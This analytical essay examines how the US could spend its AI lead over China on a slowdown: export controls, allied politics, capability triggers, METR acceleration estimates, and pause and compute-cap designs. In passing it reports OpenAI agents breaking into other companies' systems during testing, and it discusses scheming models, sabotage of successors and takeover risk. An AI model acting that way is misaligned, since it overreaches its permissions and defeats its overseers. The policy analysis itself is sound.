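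The senators focused on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms and reportedly made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia. They also asked about Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang said that he didn't believe she was a spy and that he had given her no sensitive information. Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating.

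Huang's account of Nvidia's checks suggests why smuggling is hard to stop. Servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them, and Megaspeed didn't let Nvidia look in all the boxes. Nvidia then stopped selling to Megaspeed, but it had already delivered those chips. Senators have proposed to let Congress review export licences and to track chips after their sale, though tracking would help most once the chips were switched on.

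### Have the controls slowed Chinese labs?

Comments by Chinese executives suggest that chip controls have preserved the lead. Several told interviewers that a shortage of compute was holding their labs back, and one called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge", according to Anthropic. Neither source is neutral, because the executives want to buy more chips and Anthropic wants tighter controls.

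The behaviour of Chinese labs and chip buyers is better evidence. The labs rent data centres abroad, and the buyers buy smuggled servers and accept H200s despite the tariff. They would hardly do this if Huawei could supply enough good chips.

After four years of controls, most estimates still put Chinese models only four to nine months behind. Copying and leaks in the controls partly explain why the gap is so small. China can also supply one leading lab with a mix of smuggled, weakened and domestic chips, although CSIS expects this to stop working once a single model needs millions of chips.

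A chip shortage also gives Chinese researchers a reason to find methods that need less compute. Anthropic replies that finding such methods takes many experiments, so the country with more chips will find more of these methods. The effect of the controls is hard to quantify because nobody can observe how far Chinese labs would have got without them.

### How much time could tighter controls add?

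Parrack's square-root rule for research speed implies that a lab with half as much compute works 71% as fast. The table uses this rule for a rough calculation based on the earlier example, in which half of China's progress came from copying and a full pause could last 12 months.

| Chinese compute, compared with no new controls | Speed of China's own research | Length of a full pause |
|---|---|---|
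| 100% | 100% | 12 months |
| 75% | 87% | 14 months |
| 50% | 71% | 17 months |
| 25% | 50% | 24 months |

The gains from chip controls are worth having, but large cuts in China's compute take time. Controls on sales stop new chips from arriving but leave China with the ones it has. If China's stock would otherwise double every year, even a complete stop would leave it with half of what it would have had after one year, and a quarter after two. In practice China would keep making some chips and smuggling others. New controls on rented computing could work faster, because a data centre can end a customer's access immediately.

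A government planning a slowdown would therefore benefit from tightening the controls about a year beforehand. American politics favours tightening the controls first. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said that members of both parties were "of one mind" on national security (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, also wants to restrain AI development at home and promised to fight for that in the new Congress.

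### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, says limits on sales only push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the mechanism is plausible. A Chinese lab that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, and Huawei can spend the money on better chips. CSIS reports that Huawei is allegedly testing its own EUV machine, aiming to produce 5-nanometre chips in 2026 and to make them in volume in 2027.

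Anthropic answers that Beijing began its largest chip programmes years before the controls, and that there is little evidence these programmes will challenge American and allied suppliers. Li reports that Beijing also scrutinised purchases of the H200 when Washington allowed them. This suggests that Beijing wants a domestic industry regardless of what the United States is willing to sell.

Both sides could be right, because controls could help at first and backfire later. In an invented example, China would add ten units of compute this year without controls, and that amount would grow by 50% a year. With controls, it would add only the one unit it makes itself, but its chipmakers would respond by doubling production every year. After three years, China would be adding 8 units a year instead of 34. It would take eight years for the two amounts to become equal. In this example, controls help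 a slowdown that starts in 2027 or 2028, but by the mid-2030s China would be adding more compute each year than it would have without them.

### What can the allies do, and what could they lose?

Each ally can require its companies to get a licence before exporting. The United States also claims authority over certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology or software, under its foreign direct product rule. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the rule gives Washington great power over TSMC and the Korean memory makers. Washington used the rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei.

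| Ally | Main contribution | Own restrictions on China | Main exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Printing machines | No EUV machines; limits on some DUV machines since 2023 | Nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 |
| Japan | Coatings and other machines | Limits on 23 types of chipmaking equipment since 2023 | Equipment sales to China and supplies of Chinese minerals |
| Taiwan | Manufacturing | Licences for sales to Huawei and SMIC since 2025 | A Chinese attack or blockade |
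| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Mostly follows American rules | Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China |

These governments have adopted many but not all of Washington's controls. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office, Senator Pete Ricketts complains that American limits on chipmaking equipment are stricter than those of close allies and that this "puts American companies last". So part of his concern is commercial. If ASML or Tokyo Electron can sell China a machine that an American rival can't, the American company loses the order and China still gets the machine.

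Ricketts and senators from both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April to end this difference. It would give allies 150 days to adopt American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking machines in China. If they didn't, the US Commerce Department would have to impose the restrictions on their companies. A servicing ban would be one of the few controls that affect machines China already owns. These machines need regular repairs and spare parts, so a ban could gradually reduce chip production.

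The MATCH Act could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", as People's Daily Online reports in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). He has announced a direct appeal to Congress. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden support the Dutch, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own interest because two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, are key suppliers to ASML.

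Both of those reports come from Chinese state media, which have a motive to publicise a quarrel among allies, but the quarrel is real and is largely about who sets the controls. The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said that allies must agree on controls rather than have them imposed, and offered closer coordination "on an equal footing".

China can also punish countries that cooperate with US chip controls. In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its new export rules, China announced limits on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. South Korea is vulnerable to pressure from both China and the United States. Samsung and SK Hynix have factories in China that depend on the Chinese government's goodwill and need US permission to bring in American tools.

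### Would allies help protect a lead that Washington means to spend?

Allied countries have one good reason to support chip controls. A misaligned AI that escaped human control would threaten the Netherlands and Japan as much as the United States, so allies would share the benefit of better safety work. But they would lose sales, while the American government controlled the slowdown and American companies kept the best models.

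The slowdown might also lead American labs to train fewer large models and order fewer chips, in which case the allied suppliers ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix would lose sales in the United States as well as in China. They might lose less under a cap on the share of compute that goes into improving models, because labs could still buy chips to serve customers and do safety research.

In return, allies could ask for access to American models on the same terms as American companies. The US government took two of Anthropic's models off the market for some weeks in June, so a foreign government might want a written promise that its hospitals and businesses won't suddenly lose a system they rely on. Allies could also ask to place their own evaluators in the labs and to have a say in when the slowdown ends. The Netherlands might want compensation for ASML, perhaps through guaranteed orders from elsewhere.

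Some of these requests would conflict with the security measures a slowdown needs, because they would give more people inside access and open the models to more users. The United States could offer more access to older models and let only a few vetted people use the newest ones.

Washington could instead pressure its allies, as the MATCH Act does. That might be quicker than bargaining, but a slowdown could last for years and would depend on foreign customs officers and engineers to enforce the controls. A resentful government could comply formally but investigate few violations. The Dutch parliament has warned Congress that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it aims to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

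### The danger over Taiwan

The American lead in compute depends heavily on an island that China claims as its own territory and has not ruled out taking by force. A blockade of Taiwan would cut off most of the new chips for American labs, while Chinese factories could continue to produce. If the United States began with nine units of compute to China's one and got no more, and China added half a unit a year, the ratio would fall to 6 to 1 after one year and 4.5 to 1 after two. The United States would still have a lead in compute, but it would be shrinking in the middle of a military crisis. (TSMC also makes some chips in Arizona, and Chinese factories need foreign parts, so the real decline might be slower.)

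Many Taiwanese hope their chip industry protects them, because both China and the United States would suffer if an attack destroyed it. Chip controls weaken that protection, since China has less to lose if TSMC stops making its best AI chips when it can't buy them anyway. If Beijing came to believe that American AI would soon be decisive, it might also see a blockade of Taiwan as a way to prevent that.

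An attack would still be very risky for China. It could start a war with the United States, and even if China captured the factories, it would need foreign materials, parts and engineers to keep them running. A slowdown might even make an attack less likely, since China would have less reason to take that risk if it could see that it was catching up.

Taiwan could therefore reasonably ask for a firmer promise of protection before it tightened its own controls. Japan and South Korea have defence treaties with the United States, but Taiwan has none, and the US government is deliberately unclear about whether it would fight for the island. A clearer promise might deter China, but it might also provoke it.

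### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

*2028*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, argues in detail for tighter controls. In one of its two possible futures, the United States and its allies stop most chip smuggling, cut off China's access to rented computing, restrict the machines it needs to make chips, and curb distillation. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing, so China doesn't match that year's best American models until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set rules for AI.

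In the other scenario, Washington leaves the gaps open or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster than the United States does, including in its armed forces. American chips meet so much of the demand inside China that Huawei and Alibaba can export older Chinese chips and build cheap data centres around the world.

The two scenarios differ almost entirely because of American decisions. Neither includes a Chinese breakthrough in chipmaking, a Dutch refusal to cooperate or a blockade of Taiwan, so they describe what Anthropic hopes controls would achieve but don't test how easily those controls could fail.

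Anthropic argues in *2028* that a close race would push companies to release models without enough safety testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. The same argument supports building a lead before a slowdown, although Anthropic doesn't propose that the United States use its lead to slow down. If the United States had a lead of 12 to 24 months and used half of it, it would gain at least 6 to 12 months for safety work and remain at least about as far ahead as most estimates put it today.

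### Do controls make a deal with China more likely?

Anthropic expects talks with China on AI safety to go best when the United States is far ahead. How Chinese leaders expect the gap to change probably matters more than its current size. A joint slowdown that stops the gap from growing is attractive to them if they think they will fall further behind every year, but they do better to wait if they expect Chinese chips to close the gap by 2030.

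Washington can also offer to relax its chip controls in exchange for a Chinese slowdown. The controls could make such a deal easier to check, because inspectors would have fewer Chinese chips to count and foreign manufacturers would have records of many of them.

Critics of the controls can reply that years of restrictions have led Beijing to see American policy as an attempt to hold China back. Beijing might then see a safety treaty the same way, especially if the treaty froze both countries in place with the United States ahead. Controls also lose their bargaining value as China learns to make its own chips. If they do speed up Chinese chipmaking, they shorten the time Washington has to bargain with them.

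Recent events give each side some support. The H200 decision shows Washington will relax controls after a summit, so Beijing needn't assume they are permanent. But neither government presented that decision as part of an agreement on AI safety, and if Washington allows a chip to be sold in return for a trade concession, it can't offer the same chip again in return for a slowdown. The administration issued its rule on rented computing on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi for the third time in 2026. It evidently didn't think new controls would end the talks.

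Relaxing chip controls to get a deal with China would shorten the slowdown a government could still carry out if the deal collapsed. It could reduce that risk by offering China rented computing instead of chips. If China broke its promise, the United States could cut off its access to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, within hours. Beijing would probably prefer to buy the chips, because the United States couldn't take them back.

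## At what level of AI capability should the lead be spent?

A government that can delay AI development for about a year can use that time on today's models or save it for more capable ones. Under the most detailed proposals, the government would save much of it until AI can do all of a lab's programming, or even its safety research. That makes sense if the government can tell when AI has reached that level, but in late 2026 experts disagreed about how close AI was to it.

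### What is a month worth, early and late?

Amodei thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023 but that a slowdown makes sense now, because safety researchers can learn much more from today's models. He compares alignment work on the earlier, weaker models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

His reasoning could also justify waiting longer. If researchers can learn more from the models of 2026 than from those of 2023, they should learn even more from those of 2028. The 2028 models will probably resemble the dangerous systems more closely, and they will be able to do more of the safety work.

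But a government that saves its lead may never get to use it. China could steal the best models first, a new president could drop the plan, or AI could pass the dangerous level before officials noticed. Serious harm could also come before the planned pause. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in OpenAI's July incident might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

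In an invented example, AI makes safety researchers three times as fast now and ten times as fast at some later level of capability. A twelve-month delay would then yield 36 months' worth of ordinary research now or 120 months' worth later. Waiting is better unless the chance of losing the later opportunity is above 70%, since a 30% chance of 120 months' worth of research averages out to 36.

Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, though. If their output grows only with the square root of their speed, the same delay yields about 21 months' worth of research now or 38 later, and the break-even chance of the plan to wait failing falls to 45%. Politics, theft or a missed warning could plausibly spoil a plan that has to survive for several years. But this calculation leaves out how much more researchers could learn by studying the later models, which favors waiting.

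### Three levels at which to act

Two of the best-known triggers come from the alignment roadmap for *AI 2040*, which Greenblatt co-wrote and which is labeled a very rough draft. A third, the Automated Coder, comes from the AI Futures Project.

| Level | Definition | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold speed-up | AI makes the labour in AI research about three times as fast | Guard against the models and get as much safety work from them as possible |
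| Automated Coder | A company would rather fire all its software engineers than stop using AI | Slow down hard |
| Min-H | AI has enough general ability to automate both AI research and technical safety research | Pause, and hand over to the AI once it is trustworthy |

The threefold speed-up refers to the work of researchers and engineers, not to the overall rate of progress, which also depends on compute. Below that level, the roadmap treats AI as too weak to pose a major existential risk directly or to transform safety work. Above it, labs have to take seriously the possibility that a model is scheming, or hiding its real aims from its developers. At that stage, the roadmap advises preparing for a pause but not starting one yet.

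Min-H, short for "minimum handoff", describes only what a model can do, so a model could reach Min-H and still be badly misaligned. The pause is meant to correct any misalignment and to make the model better at safety work without making it more capable in general.

### Why pause at Min-H?

The roadmap's reasoning seems to have three parts. First, safety work goes faster when more capable AI helps with it, so a lab should pause late. Second, labs can probably keep the risk fairly low until Min-H by supervising and restricting their models, but the risk grows after that. Third, an aligned model at Min-H could already manage further AI development better than people can, partly because it works much faster, so labs would gain little from making it more capable before the handoff.

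However, labs shouldn't use the whole lead before the handoff, because the AI that takes over will also need time to build safe successors while rivals are still racing.

Greenblatt and his co-author assume a lead of 1 to 12 months and mostly have a single responsible company in mind. They say the plan also suits a government that regulates its companies as far as it can without losing to China. They would slow down before Min-H in three situations.

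If the lead is large, a lab can pause early and still have enough time left at Min-H. This would hold for a government that had the one-to-three-year lead of Greenblatt's Plan B. It holds less well for the lead of several months that most 2026 estimates support.

If security is poor and China advances mainly by using leaked American models and methods, an early slowdown barely reduces the American lead, because China slows down as well. But it isn't clear that leaks account for most of China's progress. If they account for half, as in the earlier example, an early slowdown reduces the lead by less than it appears to, but still by a lot.

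The labs may also become unable to supervise their models safely before Min-H. Pausing then would be natural, but Greenblatt and his co-author would probably accept some risk of losing control to have more time at Min-H itself. A government might not want companies to take that risk on the public's behalf.

Another weakness of the plan is that safety research may depend on conceptual work whose quality is hard to check, and AI may be much worse at such work than at programming. If so, AI could be speeding up AI research enormously by the time it reaches Min-H, and a government that acted even a few weeks late could miss that level altogether.

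### Slowing down at the Automated Coder, or now

The AI Futures Project is confident that hard slowing should begin at roughly the Automated Coder milestone. When its members published their proposals in August 2026, their median forecasts for that milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. If the milestone is very near, they would start slowing immediately.

Some of them think a hard slowdown now would clearly be good on average, while others think it would be neutral or only slightly good. They disagree partly because their forecasts differ. Someone who expects the Automated Coder in 2027 has much less reason to wait than someone who expects it in 2030. All of them would start a moderate slowdown now as a trial.

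The main argument against a hard slowdown now is that it would add a lot of time before the Automated Coder but only a little afterwards. The project thinks time is most valuable late in the process, when progress is most dangerous and AI can help most with alignment and government. An early slowdown may also use up the lead that the country will need later.

The arguments for starting early are mostly that a later slowdown might never happen. A government might change its mind while it waited. By the time everyone agreed that AI had reached the Automated Coder milestone, AI might already have passed more dangerous ones. A mild slowdown now would set a precedent and give officials and inspectors practice. It could also increase the later lead if the labs used the time to improve their security.

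These arguments support a mild slowdown better than a hard one. Officials can learn how to inspect a lab, and labs can secure their data centres, without spending most of the lead. A hard slowdown now makes sense mainly for someone who thinks the Automated Coder is close or doubts that a later government would act.

### How close was AI to these levels in late 2026?

The best evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

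*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a true speedup near 1.3 or 3 times, rather than 2. METR attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

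Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than twice the research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that Anthropic's researchers must be working about ten times as fast. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) The argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If each used to supply half of it and compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Cotra's own range is about 2.5 to 3.
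2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and only labour speeds up, it has to speed up ninefold to triple the output, since output grows with its square root.
3. The easiest discoveries come first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour. This raises the estimate to about ten.

Cotra stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower, but Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up from the company's internal models.

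The same calculation gives a rough test of whether labour has sped up threefold. A threefold speed-up would make methods improve about 1.7 times as fast and raise the overall pace to about 1.4 times the old rate. METR's central estimate is well above 1.4, even if only 80% of the acceleration comes from AI, but its low estimate of 1.3 is below it. Anthropic has therefore probably passed the first of the roadmap's levels.

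An earlier calculation supports the same conclusion, but less conclusively. In July, Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Kwa based this on Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Some colleagues disagreed, and the inference depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old.

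The Automated Coder seems further away. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that required monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that required writing code to run finished models. A company could not easily replace its programmers with such agents.

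Min-H is probably even further off. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". OpenAI said in September, in an earlier report also called *Research acceleration* (2026), that people still set its research priorities and judged which results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028. Such a system might be close to Min-H if it were as good at safety research as at other research.

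That could happen sooner. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a less extreme extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such extrapolations greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He compares the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time inside the labs with the length that benchmark trends imply. The benchmark figure is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trends predicted.

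Naam's comparison is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon run whole research projects, but it doesn't refute METR's estimate. A lab can speed up its research a great deal by giving agents thousands of short tasks. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it is.

### What would count as a false alarm?

Progress can speed up for reasons that have little to do with automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. The main cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A government that treated any acceleration as the trigger for a slowdown might have slowed the labs because of a new technique whose effect would soon level off.

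The METR data raise a similar doubt. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, points out that they also fit a single jump when Anthropic built its first Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. Unlike a lasting acceleration, a jump brings the Automated Coder closer only once. METR's own estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Other labs may have sped up less, but METR also suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low.

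A false alarm would use up part of the country's lead and make people less willing to believe the next warning. The amount of lead lost depends on how much the government slows the labs. In the earlier example, where half of China's progress came from copying, a full pause of three months would use up a month and a half of the lead, and three months at half speed about three weeks. So a government could reasonably order the milder slowdown on evidence too weak to justify a pause.

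### Who decides that AI has reached the trigger?

Anthropic's safety policy already has a trigger of this kind. As Cotra explains, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to it, and when the automation of AI research is a plausible cause. In 2026 the company took months to decide whether it had met the threshold.

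In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the document called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

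On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its new model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was unsure. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going.

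If METR's suspicion about July is right, almost four months passed between the crossing and the announcement. At twice the old pace, AI would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in nearly eight months. Anthropic had all its own data, so a government that relied on public information would probably have taken longer to recognize the crossing. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

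Companies also have mixed motives. If crossing a threshold brings restrictions, a company has a reason to describe 1.97 as less than two. One that wants to sell shares may prefer to tell investors that its research is accelerating. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but Anthropic could remove anything non-public from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could speed up other developers, which is a fair concern, but removing it means outsiders have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

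A government could demand the full evidence, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for it. Officials would still have to interpret it. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

### The cost of waiting for certainty

A government that insisted on proof could easily act too late. METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had sped up 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Suppose a law took effect only when the bottom of that interval reached two. With the same proportional margin of error, the central estimate would have to reach about 2.5, and the labs would probably have passed a twofold speedup well before then.

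Better measurements may not arrive in time. METR found in early 2025 that software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. When it tried to update that result, lower pay changed which developers took part, and those who ran several agents at once could not record their time reliably. METR (2026) reported in February that AI probably helped developers more than a year earlier, but the new data were only very weak evidence of how much more.

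Staff surveys are easier to run but hard to trust. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on one in an earlier risk report, partly because the sample was small and people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. Benchmarks are also becoming less useful as the best models approach full marks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

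The Automated Coder milestone would be no easier to confirm. It is defined by whether a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI. No company will face that choice, and executives who expected a slowdown to follow would have a reason to deny that they would keep the AI. If the next stage took 18 months, as in the AI Futures Project's example, six months of argument about whether AI had reached the milestone would use up a third of that time.

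Forecasts can't replace measurement either. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate.

A government could instead act on the best estimate and respond more strongly as the evidence gets stronger. An estimate near two might start a mild slowdown, and a hard one might follow when independent inspectors judged that the Automated Coder probably existed. The law could also make the mild slowdown begin automatically unless the companies showed from their full internal data that the estimate was wrong. The companies would then have a reason to show officials the kind of evidence that Anthropic kept from the public.

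## What exactly would the companies be ordered to do?

Labs must be able to follow an order to slow down, and inspectors must be able to check that they have. A ban on selling new models would not be enough, because OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July while still in testing. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) concludes from this and similar incidents that the law has to cover how labs develop and test models as well as what they release. A law that covered only releases would also miss some of the most capable models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed results in December for three unreleased models, the newest of which scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

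In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects policymakers to try pacing eventually, and to "reach for a flawed version" unless someone works out a good one first. The broadest attempt so far to design a good version is *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project wrote in about a week in August 2026 and calls tentative. It proposes four kinds of order: a pause, minimum shares of compute for certain uses, a ban on using new models for AI research, and a ceiling on risk. A government could start with the pause, which needs the least preparation, and move on to the others as it learnt how to run them. The project advises against combining the compute shares with the ban.

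### A temporary pause

The simplest order would forbid labs to improve their most capable models, including those used only by their own staff. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government could require labs to use their chips only to serve customers with existing models and to leave the rest idle. Auditors would have few hard judgements to make, since every training run would break the rule.

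During a pause, labs could still prepare for its end by stockpiling data, making their models cheaper to run, and continuing to buy chips. If a lab doubled its chips during a twelve-month pause, its research would restart about 1.4 times as fast as before, by Parrack's square-root rule. The next and more dangerous stage of development would then take less time than if it had started a year earlier.

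The project calls compute held back in this way "dry tinder". It worries about dry tinder mainly under an international agreement, which could last many years, and less under a national pause that China's progress would end after about a year. A government could also lift the limit in stages, so labs couldn't move all their chips into research at once.

People who want a slowdown disagree about whether to pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Leicht thinks it would be a blunder to stop and later resume in a worse position. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Lifland's organization, the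 AI Futures Project, had treated the pause as a stopgap in August.

### Minimum shares of compute

A rule meant to last longer would let labs keep training new models, but with far fewer chips. In the project's example, a lab must use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. The lab keeps its revenue, and auditors who have the same access as a trusted employee check how it uses its compute.

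A lab could try to get around this by selling a friendly company access to its model. The company would use the model to generate training data and sell the data back to the lab, and the chips would be recorded as serving a customer. The project would therefore ban labs from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' conversations.

It would be harder to stop a lab from labeling its ordinary research as safety research. Much research is both, and the lab understands its work better than any inspector. The project proposes requiring labs to publish everything they do with the safety share of their chips, apart from some approved exceptions. A lab that used those chips to improve its models would then pay for all of the work but share the benefit with all its competitors.

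Requiring labs to publish their safety research removes most of the incentive to cheat, but labs would hesitate to run safety experiments on their production code if they had to reveal it. They might then learn less about the models they use. Chinese labs could also read the published work. The project would start with a safety share of about 5%, low enough that little harm would follow if labs put all of it into capabilities, and raise it to 25% once the publication rules worked.

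Larsen and Dean define capability research more broadly, to include anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This would make it harder for companies to disguise capability research as safety research, but it could also limit some useful alignment research. Training from human feedback, for instance, would have to compete with ordinary capability work for the same few chips.

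Under their proposal, the lab would log every job on its chips, recording the user, the type of chip, the hours and the data. People and AI systems would sort the jobs into categories. The lab would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of some randomly chosen projects that the lab says don't improve capabilities. An outside auditor would verify the result. The table shows their invented example of a lab before and after a slowdown, in rounded figures.

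| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Making models more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Detecting misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In this example, most of the freed compute goes to customers. If the government wants much more safety research, it has to require that separately.

Larsen and Dean think basic checks would fail against a lab determined to cheat, for example by using another company's chips or misclassifying its projects. They believe stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the lab's compute, a lab under a 15% cap could be using 21%, which by the square-root rule would make its research 18% faster than the cap allows. Tighter caps need more accurate auditing, because the same error would let a lab capped at 5% use 11%, making its research almost 50%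 faster than allowed.

To project the effect, the AI Futures Project assumed that the 70% and 25% minimums began at the Automated Coder and that published safety work helped capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. In its model, a fixed share adds most of its extra time at relatively low levels of capability, rather than at the higher levels where the project thinks time is most valuable. Applying the square-root rule to the 64% in Larsen and Dean's example gives a rough estimate that research would run at about 40% of full speed.

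A percentage cap also weakens as labs add compute. If a lab cut capability research from 64% to 15% of its compute but doubled its total compute every year, capability research would be back to its original amount of compute in just over two years. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests avoiding this with a fixed cap, such as 10% of the compute the labs had at the end of 2026.

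### Only old models may help with AI research

The government could instead limit which models labs can use for AI research. The project's best guess is a rule that a model must have finished training at least nine months earlier. Labs could still train new models and sell them immediately, so the public would get each model before the lab could use it for research. A misaligned model would also have no chance to sabotage research or shape its successor for nine months after training.

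Auditors would have to read records of what new models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The project thinks they could do this with practice. It would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but each exception would give a lab another way to mislabel its other AI research. A lab might also keep updating an old model and claim that it was still old, so the rule would have to define when an update makes a model new.

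The rule has little effect while AI contributes little to research, but a large effect once AI does most of it. It therefore allows faster progress than compute shares would at lower levels of capability, and slower progress at higher levels. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to object, because they would expect the rule to hardly slow the labs.

Amodei now proposes a milder version, a legally required waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, that an agency could lengthen. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The table shows Lifland's estimates of what these measures would do, which he made with the project's model, and Larsen and Dean's estimate for a compute cap.

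| Measure | Projected delay |
|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months; 3.5–5 months |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities | About a year to the intelligence explosion |

These are medians of very wide ranges, and they come from a model whose makers disagree about when AI will automate research. The figures for the 60–90-day wait also assume that the wait applies to every improvement, however small. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", which might let a lab advance in many small steps without waiting.

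If the effect grew in proportion to the wait, a nine-month rule would delay full automation of AI research by seven to nine months and the later milestone by well over a year. Delays that long could use up the United States' lead over China, so the government might have to shorten the wait as China got closer.

### A ceiling on risk

Limits on compute and on old models are only indirect ways to limit danger, which is what the government cares about. The AI Futures Project therefore regarded a direct limit on risk as the ideal in August. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate each lab's takeover risk over a coming period, and the government would cap the weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every lab.

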